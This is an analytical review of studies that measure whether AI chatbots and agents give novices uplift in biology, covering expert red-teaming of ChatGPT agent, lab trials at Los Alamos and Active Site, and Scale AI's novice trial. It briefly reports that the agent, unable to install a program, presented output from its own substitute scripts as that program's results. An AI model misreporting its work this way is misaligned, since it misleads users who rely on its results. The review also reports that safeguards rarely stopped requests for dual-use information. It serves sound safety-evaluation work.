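Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent, then filled in a survey. They rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. They rated it about equal to a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions. It did worse on tasks that required action, such as operating scientific software, partly because its answers were incomplete or the product malfunctioned.

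OpenAI's summary of the experts' views is more cautious than the score suggests. The experts thought the agent had the most potential to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge what they read. It might reduce days of research to minutes for them. Less experienced users would still lack practical skills, and some of the agent's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most concerned about resourceful, persistent novices, whom a one-hour quiz represents least well.

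These are informed opinions, and nobody compared them with a control arm. The 7.7 covers only the tasks that the experts chose to attempt, and it reflects questions from people who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. SecureBio, which had supplied the virology questions for deep research, found an error of the sort that a novice would miss. When the agent could not install a specialist program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's own results.

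SecureBio's assessment came closer to measuring what the agent added. Eight members of its staff used the helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The agent did about as well as o3 on virology questions chosen to include some that o3 usually failed, getting the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. SecureBio then chose ten very difficult biology questions that required a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer appeared in only one publication. The agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

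With ten questions the difference could still be luck, though not easily. If the agent had only a 15% chance on each question, which is o3's average, the probability of getting at least four right would be

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\,0.15^{k}\,0.85^{10-k} \approx 0.05$$

There is also a selection effect, because SecureBio picked questions that o3 typically got wrong. If it used the same ten runs to pick the questions and to score o3, some of o3's failures were bad luck that would not recur, and a fresh run might have scored a little above 1.5. Still, it makes sense that the agent improved on o3 only where finding and combining sources was the hard part. SecureBio considered this ability partly a new kind of help, and one particularly useful to a malicious actor.

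Two of its virologists spent about ten hours probing the agent by hand. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find, and that it could complete a request with several parts, from background to experimental design, in one interaction. The wheat-disease example illustrated this kind of help. The novice trial was poorly suited to detecting it because a quiz already divides the problem into questions, so participants don't need an agent to do that.

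### An agent that changed during the test

SecureBio had also planned to use two unpublished question sets, one on human pathogens and one on general molecular biology. It selected ten questions from each, half hard for o3 and half easy. During testing, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long, and its scores fell below o3's.

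SecureBio tested something close to an agent on the literature-search questions and something close to a chatbot on the practical laboratory questions, both under the name ChatGPT agent. Anyone who saw only the final scores might instead conclude that the agent was good at the first and poor at the second. OpenAI's card reports the change in behaviour but doesn't give its cause. SecureBio's staff noticed it because they were watching the agent work and knew how it had behaved before. A novice in a trial would probably have thought a 15-second answer was normal.

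In a trial, a change like this dilutes the result. If a share $f$ of the treatment arm's sessions runs on an altered version, then

$$\text{measured uplift} = (1-f)\,u_{\text{before}} + f\,u_{\text{after}}$$

where $u_{\text{before}}$ and $u_{\text{after}}$ are the uplifts from the two versions. Suppose that the original agent is worth 10 points, the altered one is worth nothing, and half the sessions take place after the change. The trial will measure 5 points, and organisers would need about four times as many participants to detect 5 points as reliably as 10. OpenAI did not report the dates of its novice trial or whether it froze the version. It ran the trial in successive waves while the product was still under development, so the participants may not all have used the same agent.

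Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want identifiers for both the model and the configuration around it. SecureBio's experience shows why the model's identifier alone is not enough, because the underlying model might have stayed the same while the harness stopped letting it search. Organisers can also check for changes themselves by recording how long each request takes and how many steps the agent carries out, and by submitting the same few harmless requests every morning. If an agent that normally reads for ten minutes responds in 15 seconds, they can stop the trial that day instead of finding the problem in the averages months later.

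A developer that tests early has time to act on the results, but the product will change before release. Waiting for the final version makes the results more relevant but may leave only days to run a trial. A sensible compromise would be to run the trial on a frozen early version, then repeat a small part of the trial on the final one.

### Why OpenAI chose High anyway

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, its first product with that rating, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Its main reason was that earlier models had already been very close to the threshold and the new one was somewhat better. Enough improvements that each looked minor would eventually take a model past the threshold, and no single test was likely to show when this happened.

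The novice trial is consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate the model High. That rating describes what a model could do if its safeguards failed, whereas the trial tested a product with working safeguards. The trial was part of a separate argument that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Using the quiz scores to rate the model below High would have been circular, because it would have treated results obtained with safeguards as evidence that the model did not need them.

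Other evidence gave only limited support for a High classification. In standard question tests without human participants, the helpful-only agent was the best of OpenAI's models at correcting laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert, and it was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Specialists from another firm, Signature Science, found that the agent gave no significant help with designing novel threats, which was relevant to the higher Critical threshold. The strongest support came from a small sample and a survey, namely SecureBio's literature-search questions and the seven experts.

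OpenAI's staff defended the rating as a matter of caution. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, and that an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap. Nolan also writes that the High rating means the model can give novices meaningful assistance, but OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out.

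In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, Teran praised the decision to act before there was proof. She added that the real test would be how the protections performed in the months after the launch. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block harmless biology, and planned a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. That drawback is easier to justify when the alternative is to wait for a trial to prove the danger. With about 40 people in an arm and a one-hour time limit, the novice trial would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of $d = 0.3$, or about 7 points on quiz A, even if OpenAI had tested it against zero.

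## Two laboratory trials: Los Alamos and Active Site

Quizzes and written plans do not test hands-on work. Two trials, published in December 2025 and February 2026, put novices in a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a pilot with ten people and encouraged those in the treatment arm to use deep research. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger eight-week trial with models from three developers, but did not report whether anyone used them as agents.

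### Los Alamos: ten people and a three-day procedure

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. Five, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Everyone received the same brief, materials and equipment for a routine, harmless three-day procedure. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and people who failed could try once more.

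| | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

After second attempts, the treatment arm was ahead by one person. Even the larger gap at the first attempt could easily be luck. Four people finished first time, and if ChatGPT made no difference to any of them, random assignment would still put at least three of the four in the treatment arm with probability

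$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{55}{210} \approx 0.26$$

With one success in the control arm, the result would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all five people in the treatment arm had finished.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran no such test and described the results only as consistent with uplift. They argued that significance testing makes little sense for uplift studies in general, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. They prefer a detailed record of the mistakes people make at each stage. That is sensible for ten participants, but less convincing as a general rule. Observers who see someone follow the model's advice and succeed can't tell whether she would have managed without it. Only a comparison of large enough groups can answer that.

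Expert help also weakened the comparison. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, for example with wording another prompt. This let the observers see people attempt more of the procedure, but it meant that neither arm worked entirely alone. In the treatment arm, the experts helped participants question the model, a skill that is part of what an uplift trial is supposed to measure. Most of the control arm also finished eventually, which left little room for uplift to show. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that people without AI rarely complete, split into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

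### Long reports at the bench

The pilot's observations are more useful than its scores. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that communicated by video and voice, expecting novices to prefer it. Volunteers found it distracting, had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and mostly used text instead. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident error like this can waste hours in a laboratory and tempt people to improvise unsafely.

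Switching to o1 with deep research seemed to solve the equipment problem, but participants said the answers were often far too detailed and that sifting through them slowed down the experiment. A grader with a rubric may reward a long report for covering every point, but someone at the bench needs to know what to do next and may not know which part of the report contains it. The same agent could therefore do very well in a trial of written plans and still slow down laboratory work.

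It is also unclear how much of the treatment was deep research, because Romero-Severson and colleagues did not report how many requests used it. Deep research ran on o3, so participants who turned it on were probably using a different model from those who just typed questions to o1.

### Active Site: 153 novices over eight weeks

Active Site's participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the organisers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for reaching the goals. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

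The organisers blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that arm later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Two couriers collected the samples and intermingled those from the two arms, so the staff who tested them did not know who had used AI.

There were five tasks, all with low-risk materials. Three of them (growing cells, assembly and production) formed the core sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site published these completion rates:

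| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Production | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without. The p-value was 0.759 on a one-sided test, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

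The trial had too few participants for tasks this difficult. After pilot tests, the organisers had expected about 19% of the control arm and 40% of the treatment arm to complete the core sequence. They calculated that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% completion in the arm with model access.

Outside forecasters had also overestimated completion rates, both with and without models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecast was 12% completion with the internet alone and 27% with models, but the predicted 15-point gap did not appear.

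A few very capable people account for most of the completions. Participants could attempt production only after succeeding at growing cells, so anyone who finished both assembly and production had finished the core sequence. In the control arm, 14 people completed assembly and 9 completed production. If success at one had no bearing on the other, the expected number completing both would be

$$76 \times \tfrac{14}{76} \times \tfrac{9}{76} \approx 1.7$$

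but five did. The same calculation for the treatment arm gives 2.2, and four did. With so few people deciding the main result, it would have taken only two or three more able novices in one arm to change its sign.

### Signs of partial progress

The intermediate results suggest that the models helped. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The treatment arm was ahead at 21 steps. For each task, they also estimated the odds that someone with models would get further than someone without. The posterior probability that the models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. This is the probability of any positive effect, given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, so even 96% is compatible with a very small benefit.

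In a combined analysis, the researchers estimated that the treatment arm's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control arm's, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses more of the data than the main comparison. The best reading of the trial is probably that there was a modest benefit, though there may have been none.

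The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62% without ($P = 0.025$). But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and the difference was just short of statistical significance in the full group ($P = 0.059$).

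### What participants did with the models

Active Site reported that, of the text generated by the models it made available, about 42% came from OpenAI's, 33% from Google's and 26% from Anthropic's. It did not report whether participants could turn on web search, deep research or an agent mode in those companies' products, or how often they did. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent during the trial, but the published list of additions contains only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both of which arrived in the trial's last two and a half weeks.

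Most participants in the treatment arm appear to have used the AI as a chatbot rather than an agent. They averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. That rate seems consistent with asking for one step at a time, although a few prompts could have launched long searches. The trial therefore provides evidence about chatbot use mixed with an unknown amount of agent use, so it can't serve as a test of agents.

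Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) over the eight weeks. Heavier users were not detectably better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. It is also hard to interpret because people may ask more questions when their experiments are failing. Around 40% of users never uploaded a picture, although the researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's products.

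Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos show how to hold an instrument and how fast to move, which is hard to describe in words. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without came to think that models would have helped them more.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that these results are at best partly explained by novices having good instructions but lacking the manual skill to follow them. Their team, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the treatment arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the assembly task.

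Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose components from a supplied set and decide how to join them. Of the 60 people who requested materials, Active Site counted 56 as having requested the correct ones. But many of them had requested extra components along with the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people had used the wrong components and another 4 the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

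Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded. The original success rate was 12 of 56 (21%), which made manual work look like a much bigger obstacle than it was.

As a rough upper estimate, if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the treatment arm (32%) would have completed assembly. The rate in the control arm was 18%. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at the lab work. It would give the models a 14-point advantage on a task where the trial found a slight disadvantage for them.

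The models frequently gave wrong advice on choosing the components, although this step involves only information and so should be where a model is most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and that mid-2025 models were much worse at handling badly worded requests. An agent that can open the supplied files and check its own answer might have avoided some of the errors even in 2025, but no one has tested that in a trial.

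### What an agent can do for someone at a bench

In a written task, an agent can carry out nearly every step and deliver a finished product. In a laboratory, it can find a procedure, adapt it to the available equipment, calculate quantities and interpret a file of results, but it can't feel resistance in an instrument or see that a liquid has gone cloudy. It depends on the participant to notice such problems, describe them and carry out the correction.

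All of these steps have to succeed. If each probability below is conditional on the previous steps, then

$$P(\text{problem fixed}) = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{describe}} \times p_{\text{diagnose}} \times p_{\text{correct}}$$

Suppose a novice notices half of her problems, describes 60% of those well enough, and can carry out 70% of the corrections she receives. If the agent's diagnosis is right 60% of the time, she fixes about 13% of her problems. An agent whose diagnosis was always right would raise that only to 21%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a large improvement in a model's test scores can produce a small one in the laboratory. Tests usually supply a clear description of the problem, often written by an expert, and measure only the diagnosis.

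A good agent can also raise the other probabilities. It can tell a novice beforehand what a healthy sample looks like, ask for a photograph, or suggest a check before she uses up her material. In these trials, this help depended on the participant's cooperation, and many participants never sent a picture. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who work in laboratories and outdoors, describes such settings as improvisational, uncertain and noisy. A novice may not recognise which of her observations are worth mentioning.

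An agent's half-hour search is no problem when an experiment has to stand overnight, but it is of very little use when a sample is deteriorating on the bench. Participants in Active Site's trial could use the models only during sessions and had to promise not to study the tasks at home. An attacker could run an agent every evening and have a plan by the next morning, so the trial may have left out the hours when an agent would help most.

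Current agents have trouble deciding what to do next, even with a complete record of an experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Those criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so a reasonable alternative could lose marks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose correctly. An experienced scientist could easily supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not.

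### How far the results apply to newer systems

The main objection to both trials is that they tested old models with inexperienced users. Active Site gave everyone four hours of general AI training but no practice on the tasks, whereas a determined person would have months to improve. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, adds that people may learn slowly and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. If either argument is right, the result understates how much the same models could help a skilled user, and the reanalysis gives a reason to expect newer models to help more.

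Forecasts based on test scores had already failed once. Only a laboratory trial shows how much of the gain Zhang found on computer-based tasks carries over to physical work. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for assembly, 17 still failed, and better advice about components would not have helped them.

That reply justifies running physical trials but doesn't make a 2025 result current. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cautions against using its results as a worst-case estimate. The treatment effect is the part most likely to be out of date. The control arm's results should last longer, because people with no AI and no training will be about as unskilled at lab work in 2027 as they were in 2025.

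The control arm's results are less reassuring than the headline result. The organisers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the control arm managed it with the internet alone. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that security experts risk relying too much on inexperience as a defence. The cell-growing result supports their argument, but the low success rates for assembly and production count against it. Even those low rates came from a setting that was easier than real life in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

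### Trials since then

No group appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial of agents since these two. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on Active Site's trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues described trials with more advanced models as future work. Developers have turned to testing agents on laboratory data without participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduced 100 tasks based on raw results, because tests that use figures chosen for published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments. Such tests measure how well an agent diagnoses a problem, but not whether a person in the laboratory would notice it.

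METR proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't take it back. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because reliable ones take months to develop.

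Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost. It thinks giving participants another model to use would be straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. But measuring an agent's effect separately would be more expensive. If 6.6% of the control arm complete the core tasks, a trial needs about 310 people in each arm, four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Easier tasks, or a main measure based on the steps people reach, would reduce that number.

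Both trials also assumed that the person asking the AI for help does the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site and Zhang studies, points to a largely unexplored case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment that trained staff or laboratory robots then carry out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter, so the outcome would depend much more on the quality of the written plan.

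## Novices with several models and Gemini Deep Research

Computer-based tasks need no manual skill, so a trial that uses only these tasks tests how much AI helps with reading, reasoning and design. In February 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests training data, published such a trial with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Zhang, its first author, reports that novices with access to several models, including Gemini Deep Research, did far better than novices with the internet alone. On most tasks, though, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models. Active Site saw no such gap between novices with and without models in its laboratory trial.

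### Participants and tasks

Zhang recruited 57 people and classed them as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. The other 47 had a background in science or technology and could program in Python. Some people in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts. The screening may also have admitted people with laboratory experience, since one control participant's notes mention drawing on past lab work.

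The group of ten answered all the questions in six of the eight task sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, as in OpenAI's crossover trial. Anything they learned from a model could therefore carry over to the next question and make the uplift look smaller. Zhang randomly assigned the 47 programmers to an arm, and most did one long task each.

In three of the sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and a partly correct selection earned no credit. Random guessing on $n$ statements gets them all right with probability $2^{-n}$, which is 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. A score that would be poor on an ordinary exam can therefore be good on these sets. The remaining sets included short written answers, programming tasks and a virology design task with a 13-hour limit. Every half hour, participants recorded their best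 answer so far and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

Control participants used ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. Most of those doing the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang argues that this gave them little reason to cheat. Without a bonus, they also had less incentive to persist with a hard question.

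### How much the models helped

The table gives the scores that Zhang published as numbers. A dash means the score appears only in a chart or was not collected.

| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (60 questions) | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (40) | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
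| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (40) | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench (28) | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (18) | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – |
| World Class Biology (20) | 6 hours | – | – | – |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, task with the largest gain | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

People with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets. Zhang gives a confidence interval only for the pooled effect, which is 4.16 with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Although the paper describes this as being 4.16 times "more accurate", the figure is a ratio of odds. From a control accuracy of 5%,

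$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.219, \qquad \frac{0.219}{1+0.219} \approx 0.18$$

so accuracy rose to about 18%, or three and a half times the control arm's. The ends of the interval correspond to about 12% and 27%.

If the two people who answered each question were in different arms, we can estimate a rough interval for each question set. The gain would be 31 points, give or take 18, on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 23 points, give or take 13, on the Virology Capabilities Test. Both gains are clearly above zero, but the intervals are probably too narrow because the same ten people wrote all the answers. Zhang calls the roughly fourfold increase on the pathogen test the most extreme case. The ratio on the virology test is larger, at 5.4, but only because the control arm scored so close to zero there.

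The largest gain in points came from one of the three programming tasks. About 15 people attempted it, and the scores match 7 successes out of 9 with models and 1 out of 6 without. If those were the actual counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about 3.5% of the time. The true gain is probably smaller, because this was the largest of several results. On another programming task, everyone in both arms scored zero.

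Scale Labs, the company's research arm, writes in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. But the longest task showed no gain. Zhang's explanation is that everyone doing it received the key scientific paper at the start, so they only had to interpret it, not find it. That is plausible, and it suggests that much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right source. Testing this explanation would have required some participants to work without the paper.

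More time did not close the gap between people with models and the control arm. On most sets, the scores of people with models kept rising from one checkpoint to the next, while the control arm's scores barely moved. One control participant wrote that the available sources were too complex to understand. Models may help such people mainly by explaining the material, which a search engine doesn't do however long they use it.

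### The comparison with experts

Zhang had expert scores for four sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The experts had web search but no AI, and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes.

The gaps between novices and experts are only a few questions wide. The novices' lead of 5.5 points on the virology test is about three questions out of 60, and their lead on the pathogen test is about four out of 40. The experts' lead in molecular biology is about three out of 40. With so few questions, luck could explain any one of these gaps. It is safer to conclude that models brought people with no training in biology to roughly the level of hurried specialists. That is still remarkable, given that the same people scored 5% and 10% on two of these tests without help.

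These scores also do not show that the novices had become experts. After one question, a participant with access to models wrote that it had felt more like finding answers than learning the principles behind them. Someone who works this way can pass the test without being able to tell when the next answer is wrong.

### Models alone

On most of the question sets for which Zhang had data, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used models. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

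A lack of tools can't explain why the novices scored lower than the models, because the novices had more of them. They could search the web, consult several models and work for an hour and a half. On the question sets, Zhang gave each model the question without worked examples and used a standard testing program to collect and mark its answer. The paper mentions no web search for these runs.

Comparing participants with the best model is a little unfair to the participants, because Zhang identified the best model after seeing the scores, while they had to choose beforehand. Some of the best model's lead is also luck. If four equally good models each had a 40% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, the top scorer would score around 48%. That 8-point advantage is too small to explain a 24-point gap.

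The novices scored about the same as the average model on the pathogen test, 41.3% to 41.1%. They did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test from which Zhang took 18 questions, scoring 27.8% against 10.7% for the average model and 21.1% for the best. Zhang attributes this to the value of human-AI interaction on open-ended problems, but the evidence for that is thin, since the lead over the best model is about one question. Some participants had also found questions from this set posted in full online, so Zhang stopped collecting data on it early. Those pages could have helped participants with a browser but not models without one.

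In the appendix, assisted novices also beat the average model on the long virology task. The models had web access and other tools for this task, so these are the only stand-alone runs in the study that clearly resemble an agent. Zhang ran four models ten times each on every part of the task. The models received no copy of the key paper, but they consistently found the relevant literature themselves. Two of the four refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal scored zero. If those two had refused everything, the reported average would be half the average of the two that answered. The novices' advantage on this task may therefore reflect refusals and have little to do with skill. The marking also differed. The organisers had accidentally left a required section out of the human participants' instructions, so they dropped the matching criteria from the human rubric only.

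Zhang reports no results for Gemini Deep Research working without a human user. The finding that models outscored the people using them therefore rests mainly on chat models answering each question in a single response. It is unknown whether a deep-research system would also have outscored its users on these tasks.

### Why the novices fell short

The published averages put a limit on how much of the models' knowledge reached the answer sheet. Let $m$ be the share of questions that a model alone gets right, $k$ the share of those on which the participant also submits the right answer, and $r$ the share of the model's failures that the participant gets right. Then

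$$\text{participant's score} = m\,k + (1-m)\,r$$

In molecular biology, $m$ is 0.492 and the score is 0.253. Even if the novices never correctly answered a question that the model would have failed ($r = 0$), $k$ would be only about 0.51. They therefore submitted a different answer on roughly half the questions that the model could answer.

They may have prompted the models badly, chosen the wrong answer when models disagreed, or overridden a correct one. The platform logged every message except those to Deep Research, but the paper reports little from these logs beyond the number of messages each model received. Its evidence on behaviour comes mostly from participants' written notes, which cover only what they remembered and chose to mention. A language model blinded to study arm sorted these notes into categories.

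Zhang's main explanation is weak prompting. According to the notes, 81% of participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once, for example by pasting in the question. The models received something similar when they worked alone, so for people who regularly pasted in questions, prompting can't be the whole problem. But the notes don't show how often participants did this, or with which model. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages, and some of the rest went to smaller models such as o4-mini. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were weak when requests were badly worded, which makes poor prompting a more credible explanation for 2025 than for 2026.

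Of the participants, 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. One described two models contradicting each other on a practical point and consulted outside sources to settle it. Such disagreement can explain why novices scored below the best model, but it can't easily explain why they scored below the average model on several sets. Someone who put the full question to every model and picked an answer at random would, over many questions, match the average model's score. To score lower, novices must have tended to choose the wrong answer, or the models must have given them worse answers than the models gave when working alone.

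Overriding correct output would produce such a result. About 83% of participants checked a model's answer at least once, and 65% gave reasoning of their own. Zhang suspects that they trusted the models too little, and reports that those who deferred more also scored better. This is weak evidence that deferring improved scores, because people may defer more readily when a question is easy and the models all agree. Checking also has benefits. In Zhang's statistical model, access to AI raised the share of responses that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67. Only 17% of participants with AI models made such corrections in the raw data, so the 37-point estimate seems to depend heavily on the statistical model.

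The participants' confidence ratings support the idea that they struggled to recognise a right answer. When people with models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control arm.

An analyst could settle much of this by checking the message logs to see what the models had told the participant before each wrong answer. If no model had given the right answer, the prompt or the choice of model was at fault. If only some had, the participant chose badly among them, and if all had, the participant overrode them. Training in prompting would help with the first problem but not with a participant who distrusts a correct answer. Zhang did not publish such a breakdown.

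### What Deep Research contributed

Participants in the treatment arm could move freely among o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Claude models and several others, and could also send requests to Gemini Deep Research. Zhang defends this design as realistic, because a malicious user can compare answers from several companies' products, and a trial of one model would miss whatever the combination adds. However, the pooled figure of 4.16 applies to all the tools together and can't be attributed to any one developer's product.

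Zhang added Claude Opus 4 to the bundle when the model came out halfway through the trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang found no significant effect on the results. With perhaps six users, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

Deep Research is the part most relevant to the study of agents, and participants used it in 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. The organisers asked them to use it sparingly and limited them to one request an hour, which allowed at most two runs per question on the four sets with a 90-minute limit. Participants had to hand in the reports it produced, so Zhang had a record of when they used it. The paper does not compare scores with and without Deep Research or isolate its effect in any other way.

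The pooled result leaves almost everything open. Let $c$ be the average uplift from the rest of the bundle and $d$ the extra benefit of Deep Research on the tasks where people used it. Accuracy rose by about 12 points overall, so

$$c + 0.375\,d \approx 12$$

The 12-point gain could have come entirely from the chat models. It could also have come entirely from Deep Research, which would then have added 32 points whenever people used it. Deep Research may even have hurt performance, with the chat models making up the difference.

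Splitting the scores by use would not have isolated the effect of Deep Research, because participants chose when to use it. Suppose they used it only for hard questions, on which they would otherwise score 10%, and used chat models for easier ones, on which they scored 25%. If Deep Research added 10 percentage points, they would score 20% on the hard questions. A simple comparison would then show Deep Research lowering scores by 5 points, even though it had raised them. If the most diligent participants used it most, the comparison could instead overstate its benefit.

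Random assignment would remove this bias. The ten people who answered the question sets were already switching between two conditions, so Zhang could have added a third, with the chat models but not Deep Research, without needing a new kind of participant or equipment. But a reliable estimate would have needed many more questions, because each condition would have had a third of the answers instead of half, and the difference between the two AI conditions is likely to be smaller than the gap between AI and no AI.

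Amazon's trial did not have this ambiguity, because Gupta and colleagues gave participants a single model and tried to balance earlier experience with AI across the groups. They found no meaningful gain on biological plans, a result that applies to that model and that task. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of the biological cases, so here too, some expert-level help did not clearly improve what people wrote.

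### How often safeguards got in the way

The models had their ordinary safeguards, yet Zhang reports that 89.6% of the participants who used them had little difficulty obtaining information that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The paper concludes that current safeguards do little to mitigate the misuse of AI in biology.

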